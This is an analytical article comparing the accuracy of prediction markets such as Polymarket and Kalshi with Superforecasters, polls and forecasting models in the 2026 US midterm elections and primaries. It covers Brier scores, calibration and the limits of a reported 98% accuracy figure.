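The table shows five of the races. Good Judgment's figures for Alaska can be worked out from the scores it published for both possible winners while officials were still counting. If a forecaster gives the Democrat a chance of *p*, the race's Brier score is (1 − *p*)² if the Democrat wins and *p*² if the Democrat loses, so the score is 2*p* − 1 higher with a loss than with a win. Polymarket's average over 16 races would have been 0.029 higher with a Republican win. Multiplying by 16 gives a difference of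 0.46 for Alaska, so *p* was about 73%.

| Race | Superforecasters | Polymarket | Democrat's winning margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 4.2 points |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 5.4 points |
| Alaska | about 68% | about 73% | 4.4 points |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 5.3 points |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 7.1 points |
| **Average Brier score** | **0.117** | **0.150** | |

Iowa was the only one of the 16 races in which Polymarket and the Superforecasters favoured different candidates, and it accounts for about two-fifths of the Superforecasters' advantage. If the Democrat, Josh Turek, had lost there, their lead across all 16 races would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. Polymarket was closer to the result in Alaska, Maine and Nebraska.

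The Superforecasters also gained from being more confident about Democrats in a year when Democrats beat expectations. A single shared error, in the polls or in how traders read them, could explain much of the gap. The comparison would be stronger if it included a year when polls overestimated Democrats.

With South Carolina added to the five races, prices implied that an average of 2.0 favourites would lose, and two did, in Iowa and South Carolina. By that count the prices were well calibrated. But they also implied only 3.5 Democratic wins, and Democrats won all six. The chance of that was about 3% if the races were independent, and 30% if they moved together as closely as the prices allow. The six races aren't a fair sample, because South Carolina was chosen as a well-known miss. The most likely explanation is still that traders were about right on how uncertain each race was but missed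 a national shift that affected all six.

### What the primaries showed

In the Texas Democratic Senate primary, traders did better than the polls on Talarico, who won. But in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor in August, Kalshi traders gave Francesca Hong a 95% chance of winning, and polls also had her ahead. She lost to David Crowley, who had dropped out, re-entered the race and trailed badly in the polls. Yglesias notes that market prices gave no sign of an upset.

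Traders improved on the polls in Texas. In Wisconsin they may have been too confident in a polling lead, although a 95% favourite should lose one time in 20. These two results don't show which happens more often.

Yglesias collected prices for every primary on Kalshi and Polymarket. Candidates priced at 75% won about 75% of the time, and longshots were slightly overpriced. Primaries are a useful test because their results are more independent of one another than November's, which a national swing between Democrats and Republicans can shift together.

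Yglesias is still lukewarm in his conclusion because, for American elections, good calibration was hard to distinguish from "assuming the polls are correct is a good betting strategy". Traders who copied sensible readings of the polls would also be well calibrated, but a reader who had already seen those polls would learn very little from their prices.

Shortly before the midterms, the Wall Street Journal listed market misses in Wisconsin, Serbia and Brazil, where favourites lost after reaching odds as high as 90%, according to Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026). If these had been the only three elections with such favourites and the prices were right, the chance of three upsets would have been about one in a thousand. But exchanges list hundreds of elections. Among 100 with favourites at 90%, about ten upsets would be expected even if the prices were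 right, so a journalist could easily find several to list.

### The New York Times comparison

A New York Times analysis published on November 6 found that prediction markets "performed no better than election forecasts" for most of the campaign, but did better as election day approached. The Times attributes the change to forecasts and polls becoming stale, according to Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026).

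According to Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, the newspaper's analysis ranked FiftyPlusOne first for accuracy over the whole cycle. The analysis scored individual races, not control of either chamber, and its summary chart covered the last 90 days. Morris has an interest in reporting that ranking, but also admits that markets beat FiftyPlusOne on individual races in the final days.

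Polls become stale because they describe the days when people answered them. Suppose a Democrat gains 2 points over two weeks and the typical poll in the average is a week old. The average is then 1 point behind. If it shows a tie, with a standard error of 4 points, adding the missing point would raise the Democrat's chance from 50% to 60%. Traders can respond to late news, early voting and rumours about private polls before the next public poll comes out. They can also keep trading on election day, after forecasters have published their last update.

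Democrats' late gains made this advantage unusually valuable in 2026. In Kansas, Polymarket's price for the Democrat, Adam Hamilton, rose from 38% on October 26 to 53% on November 2, and he won. But the Superforecasters had already given him a 52% chance on October 26, so the market's late improvement in that race only brought its forecast into line with theirs.

Late trading could explain the pattern just as well as stale polls. If most betting on congressional races came late, as it did in 2024, summer prices in many races reflected a few small bets, while November prices reflected far more money. Researchers could test the two explanations by checking whether the markets improved most in races without recent polls, which would suggest stale polls were the reason, or in races where trading grew fastest, which would suggest late trading was.

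Earlier in the campaign, the markets were about as accurate as the forecasts, but this is also weak evidence that traders added information, because they could have copied the forecasts. To show that they did add information, someone would have to find that prices and forecasts combined were more accurate than the forecasts alone.

In Morris's own grading, FiftyPlusOne's forecasts of Senate races beat Kalshi's on 94 of the last 95 days and Polymarket's on 92. For House races, the same grading gave the markets a slight edge for much of the summer, with FiftyPlusOne catching up in the autumn. The Times found nearly the reverse pattern. The two analyses may have used different races, or different ways of interpreting prices when few people were trading.

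*Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (McClure, 2026) compared Polymarket with Silver's model on House races. McClure was surprised to find Polymarket more accurate, but warns against drawing a general conclusion from one election. The result is still some evidence against the idea that models always beat markets in obscure districts, as they seemed to in 2024.

Markets did better in comparisons with raw polls. Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, reports that markets largely outperformed late polls at identifying the winners of several key races. As in earlier years, raw polls are an easier benchmark to beat than a forecast that has already adjusted them. The Times analysis is the most useful of these comparisons because it used forecasts, followed the markets for months, and didn't evaluate the newspaper's own forecast.

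### The claim of 98% accuracy

An unnamed person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Polymarket's election forecasts were about 98% accurate. If this means that the favourite won 98% of the time, the figure is much less impressive than it sounds, because most races are safe.

Suppose Polymarket had listed all 470 congressional races and 450 of them were safe. Traders who got every safe race right and tossed a coin for the other 20 would be right about 460 times, or 98%, despite knowing nothing about the races people wanted forecasts for.

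Predicting that each party would keep all its seats would have been right in about 88% of the 470 congressional races, since roughly 55 seats changed hands. An accuracy of 98%, if it held across all 470, would be a real improvement, but public ratings and forecasts would also have easily beaten 88%.

Market accuracy falls when fewer seats are safe, as the Senate results show. Polymarket's favourites lost in Iowa and South Carolina, and almost certainly in Mississippi. Counting Mississippi as a loss, the favourites won at most 32 of 35 races (91%), and at most nine of the 12 races decided by less than 10 points (75%). The University of Virginia's Center for Politics, which predicted a winning party in every Senate race, missed the same three states.

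The way an exchange writes its contracts can also raise the accuracy figure. A primary with ten candidates may have ten separate contracts, one for each candidate. If traders favour the wrong candidate, they are wrong about that candidate and the winner, but right that the other eight will lose. Counting each contract separately therefore gives 80% accuracy, even though the market failed to predict the winner.

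Whether a market looks accurate also depends on when its price is read. Traders kept buying and selling as officials counted the votes, and Kelly Ye of the trading company Talos told Reuters that they "priced the midterm outcome within hours". In South Carolina, the price on Tuesday afternoon counts as a miss, but one from later that night, once Andrews had clearly won, would count as a success.
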